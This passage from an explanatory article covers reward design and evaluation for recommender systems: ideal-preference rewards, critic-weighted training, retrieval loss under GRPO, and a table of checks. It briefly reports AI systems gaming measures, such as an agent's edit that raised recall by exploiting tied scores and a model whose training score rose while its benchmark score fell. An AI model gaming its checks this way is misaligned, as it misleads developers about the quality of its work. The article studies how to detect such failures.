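
A platform could also ask people what they would like to want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) had 898 people rate how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal preferences for ten of the articles from their responses to the other 42.

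They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new people. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions favoured different articles. The ratings below use a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
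| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People clicked less on the articles that matched their ideals and enjoyed them less, but felt better off afterwards. This is some of the clearest evidence that a different reward could serve what users want on reflection better than clicks do. Participants also said they would pay more for the service, which gives companies a reason to consider such a reward.

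However, everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had chosen not to, whereas on a real platform people benefit only from articles they open. A rough way to adjust for this is to count points above the bottom of the "better off" scale and treat an unread article as worth zero. The ideal recommendations then average 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 and the others 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14, so almost all of the advantage disappears. This calculation treats the points on the scale as equal steps and leaves out whatever people would have read instead, but it shows that a reward for ideals has to account for whether people will follow the recommendation.

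Participants may also have felt that they ought to approve of the worthier article. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other model a paternity scandal. Predicted ideals are still a proxy, so a generator that writes its own headlines could learn to make any article sound good for the reader. Asking people about 52 articles is manageable, but the method would not scale to a catalogue of millions.

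### Rewards for a stated need

A language model can also adapt its recommendations to a written request. In *FlexRec*, Pan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to rank 30 candidates according to a need stated in the prompt. The need could be to match the user's interests, explore new topics or promote trending items.

Pan and colleagues built each of these needs from existing data, and no user stated any of them. For short videos, they measure interest by the share of the video that the user watched. The score for exploration is an item's similarity to the user's history, with a bonus if its topic is new to them. The score for trends is 70% similarity and 30% popularity over the past day. A person who asks for something new may want more than an unfamiliar topic tag, and promoting trends may serve the platform more than the user.

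Since most users have responded to few items, a second model, which Pan and colleagues call a critic, fills in the missing responses. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.37 with the real share watched. The critic also estimates the variance of its own error, and training gives less weight to rollouts whose rewards are uncertain:

weight = min(1, (1/variance) / (group average of 1/variance))

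If three rollouts have variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, their weights are 1, 1 and 0.33. Pessimistic scoring would lower the third rollout's reward, whereas this method shrinks that rollout's update in either direction. Without the weights, accuracy on short videos rose quickly but declined later in training. Pan and colleagues attribute the decline to the critic's accumulating errors. The weights largely prevented it and raised the final NDCG@5 from 0.566 to 0.595.

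A model trained only to match interests did not reliably follow the other instructions. When the prompt asked for trending short videos, training raised NDCG@5 from 0.540 to 0.563 but lowered the share of the best items that reached the top five from 23.0% to 16.7%. Training on all three needs together worked better.

FlexRec also avoids the problem of unfamiliar outputs because a separate retrieval model picks the 30 candidates and the language model only ranks them. If the language model could propose anything in the catalogue, the critic would have to score items much less like those it was trained on, and its uncertainty estimates might fail there too.

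## How can a developer tell that the reward has failed?

Training usually raises whatever reward a developer chooses, so a rising reward doesn't show that the recommendations have improved. Offline accuracy and A/B tests provide further evidence, but each can miss a failure. Even when recommendations get worse, the reward may not be the cause, because reinforcement learning can damage a recommender even when the reward doesn't come from a ranking model.

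### What the usual checks miss

A reward model's scores cannot show where the model is wrong, but Kuaishou's engineers also use their reward model to compare versions of the generator. In one comparison from the *OneRec Technical Report*, they increased the number of videos generated per request from 8 to 1,024. The P-Score rose by 376%, from 0.081 to 0.386, while the predicted view-through rate rose by only 0.9%, from 0.944 to 0.953. Other predicted responses rose by 48% (long views) to 155% (comments). These predictions come from Kuaishou's deployed ranking model, so the comparison does not measure what viewers did.

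If the figures describe the best of the generated videos, as the name Pass@K suggests, some of the increase was inevitable, because a longer list would raise them even if the scores were random. The highest of 8 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 is 3.2 above. The P-Score is also less trustworthy for a generator that has trained on it.

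Offline accuracy depends on what the earlier system showed. Suppose a music service recommends a pop song to 1,000 people and 200 play it. If it had recommended a jazz track instead, 300 would have played it. The log contains 200 plays of the pop song and none of the jazz track, so a generator that always recommends the pop song gets a perfect hit rate on these plays, while one that always recommends the jazz track gets zero.

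A fall in offline accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on Kuaishou's live streams, with a generator that proposes 604 candidates. GRPO raised the predicted click score by 1.95% but lowered the hit rate from 82.66% to 82.33%. The paper's own method leaves the generator unchanged and adds a click score when choosing each code of the Semantic ID. This lowered the hit rate slightly more, to 82.29%, yet in a two-week live test it raised the click-through rate by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. The live test did not include the GRPO version, so GRPO's lower hit rate could mean worse recommendations or just different ones.

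An A/B test records real responses to the items the generator proposes, so it avoids the ranking model's errors, but a test that counts only clicks can't show whether people benefited. The result also depends on which response the test counts. In *Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent at Pinterest directly edited the parameters of an image-search model and kept the edits that raised its offline recall, the share of relevant images it found. The team tested six versions live, each on about 10 million users for about a week. All six increased the number of times users enlarged an image, the response that dominated the recall measure, but five reduced saves. When the team changed the target to favour saves, saves rose by between 8.4% and 10.7%. These increases cover only saves of images supplied by the edited model. Pinterest's ranking model placed those images higher,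 which took views away from other sources, so the gain for the whole site could be much smaller.

### When reinforcement learning itself does the damage

*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* shows that a generator can lose good candidates even when its reward contains no predictions. Its experiments use the rule reward with a ranking penalty, so errors in a ranking model can't explain the results. They train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO after SFT, using five Amazon datasets, and rank the entire catalogue for each test user before and after GRPO.

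| Dataset | Hit rate in top 10: SFT → GRPO | Hit rate in top 500: SFT → GRPO | Top 500 with the remedy described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 15.97% → 16.41% | 52.84% → 47.69% | 52.14% |
| Industrial | 13.19% → 13.70% | 53.23% → 51.72% | 53.63% |
| Beauty | 4.80% → 5.27% | 37.16% → 36.67% | 37.39% |
| Toys | 5.00% → 5.50% | 35.18% → 35.14% | 35.60% |
| Sports | 3.70% → 3.52% | 29.88% → 29.21% | 30.11% |

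A developer who looked only at the top ten would see an improvement on four of the five datasets. But many platforms pass hundreds of candidates from the generator to a separate ranking model, and the longer list got worse, though the loss was large only on Office. On that dataset, when the user's real next item had ranked between 11th and 50th after SFT, its median position fell from 26th to 44th. When it had ranked between 51st and 100th, its median position fell from 72nd to 136th.

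The generator also concentrated its output on fewer items. On Office, the entropy of its output, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over items, fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats. This is equivalent to going from an even choice among about 400 items to an even choice among 22. Concentration alone can't lower the hit rate at any depth, because making the top items more probable doesn't change the order of the items, so training must also have changed that order.

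*Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* traces the reordering to negative advantages. Suppose a generator suggests black ink to many people who buy office supplies, but most of them buy something else next. Whenever a group of rollouts includes the item they bought, the ink gets a negative advantage and the update lowers its score. All users share the same network, so the ink's score also falls for similar shoppers who would have bought it. If the ink is missing from those shoppers' rollouts, every reward in the group is zero, and the update doesn't raise the ink's score again.

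Two experiments support this explanation. Training only on positive advantages eliminated the loss in the top 500, but also the gain at the top of the list. Training only on negative advantages lowered the hit rate in the top 500 by 19 to 21 points. The damage was also predictable. Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers calculated which items would attract the most penalties. Among Office users whose next item was in the most penalised group, the hit rate in the top 500 later fell by 23.4 points.

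The usual KL penalty offers little protection because GRPO calculates it only on the rollouts. The proposed remedy adds a penalty for changing the relative scores of 16 items that are not in the rollouts. On Office, this recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost and kept the gain at the top of the ranking.

A ranking model's score might do less of this damage, since it can give several plausible items above-average rewards. But GRPO still makes every item that scores below its group's mean less likely. The fall in hit rate that Yang and colleagues found with GRPO could therefore come from the click score, the training method or both.

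Control runs can help separate these causes. A developer can train copies of the same generator on different rewards, keeping the number of steps and the learning rate the same. If recommendations also narrow when the reward is random, the updates themselves are probably responsible. A random reward would not reveal the loss of recall, however, because it rewards and penalises each item about equally often. Detecting that loss requires a run with the rule reward. A run with more SFT and no reward shows how much improvement comes from extra training alone. In the Amazon experiments by Li and colleagues, neither the random reward nor the rule reward caused exposure collapse.

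### A workable set of checks

No single check covers all three gaps between the score and the user. Developers can run several quick checks during training and slower ones before and after release.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second scorer trained on different data | Errors specific to the reward model | Errors that both scorers share |
| Randomised traffic | Wrong scores on items the old system rarely showed | Clicks that users regret |
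| Accuracy by item popularity | Losses for users with less common tastes | Good items missing from the log |
| Count of different items shown | Exposure collapse | Whether the variety suits each user |
| Random-reward run | Narrowing caused by the updates themselves | Harm from consistent penalties |
| Rule-reward run | Harm that occurs without a ranking model | Faults shared by all rewards from the log |
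| Surveys | Engagement that users don't value | Effects that users don't notice |
| Long-running holdout group | Effects that build up over months | Harm to people who keep coming back |

A second scorer can show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model that was trained on medical questions, with written grading criteria as the reward, and tested on a separate benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the benchmark score peaked at 31.2%. The benchmark score then declined while the training score kept climbing to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. For a recommender, the second scorer should ideally learn from randomised traffic, so that it doesn't share the biases of the ordinary log.

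Testing a reward model on its own is not enough. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) discusses findings that a reward model's reported accuracy often correlates poorly with the quality of the model trained on it. The paper recommends checking calibration and comparing outputs for the same input, which for a recommender means comparing items for the same user.

Randomised traffic allows a more direct test. A developer can select the random showings in which the item was one the trained generator would be likely to recommend to that user, then compare the predicted click rate with the real one. Suppose the ranking model correctly predicts a 3% click rate across all random showings, but predicts 6% for the selected ones when their real rate is also 3%. The model is then accurate on average but overestimates clicks on the items the generator has learned to recommend. With 1,000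 selected showings, the standard error is only about half a percentage point, so the difference would be clear. Because the test pools many users and items, it needs far less data than estimating each item's click rate separately.

By withholding items at random, a developer can also find out whether the reward credits recommendations for things users would have done anyway. Instagram used to choose which notifications to send by predicted clicks. Meta (2022) reports that choosing them by how much they were estimated to increase activity substantially reduced the number sent, with no decline in engagement.

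Averages can hide harm to particular users, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments, so a developer should also measure accuracy separately for popular and less popular items. Counting how many different items the model recommends first is even easier because it needs no labels, but the count should cover the same users before and after training.

The measures can also be faulty. In one of Hou and colleagues' tests, an edit that gave many images identical scores raised recall from 0.626 to 0.639. The evaluation counted only images that scored strictly higher than the right one, so ties helped the model. The team then began counting ties against it too. They also found that 23% of the larger effects they rechecked reversed direction on another day, so they kept some days' data out of the search. The edited models still did better on those days, on a larger catalogue and on measures the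 agent had not optimised. Hou and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out biases common to every day's data.

Surveys can help a developer tell whether engagement reflects benefit to users, but only if some of the answers are kept out of training. If a generator trains on predicted answers to a question, more favorable answers to that question are weaker evidence of benefit. The developer can get a more independent check by asking a different question or by asking the next day.

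### Long-running holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who keep an older version of a service while everyone else receives changes. Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day, and its holdout group sees none of the changes. Comparing this group with other users measures the combined effect of the changes over time, as Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. To isolate the effect of a reward, a platform would need a holdout group whose generator was not trained on that reward but was otherwise the same.

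Short tests can get even the direction of an effect wrong. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes Facebook data scientists who sent some users only a few notifications for a year. These users visited less at first, but their visits gradually recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than other users. An early gain also became a loss in Facebook's two-year test of ranking without its quality terms, described earlier.

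Google found a similar reversal with advertising. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes "ads blindness", a decline in users' tendency to interact with ads. The underlying paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes such changes to the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked. According to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research, showing fewer ads earned less money in the short term but more in the long term, and Google halved the advertising on mobile devices. A generator trained on predicted clicks could similarly teach people to ignore the feed if its recommendations disappoint them.

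Early measures can also undervalue a good change. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that learned to recommend shows people would keep returning to. The system raised the number of active days per recommendation shown, counted over 60 days, by 7%, but it led to slightly fewer discoveries of new shows. A test that counted only discoveries would have favoured the old system.

Even retention can mislead if the test is short. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves that an A/B test can show more users staying even though the new algorithm permanently makes the service worse at keeping them. Suppose a change keeps 100 extra casual users for two more months each but drives away 50 loyal users who would each have stayed for ten. The test initially shows 50 more users, but the service gains 200 months of use and loses 500.

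Long holdouts are too slow to guide each training run, and they require many users. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that Netflix has found it hard to link changes in its recommender to retention, partly because most subscribers stay anyway. Holdouts can also miss effects that reach everyone. If a new reward leads creators to make more clickbait, the holdout group will see some of it too.

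A platform can combine a holdout with a direct measure of how much people value the service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) studied Facebook users who had received no ads in their feeds as part of a nine-year experiment. They compared how much users with and without ads valued Facebook, using an experiment in which people could deactivate their accounts, and found no significant difference in a sample of 53,083 people. The same method could compare users of two generators, although a valuation of the whole app might not detect a modest change in its recommendations.
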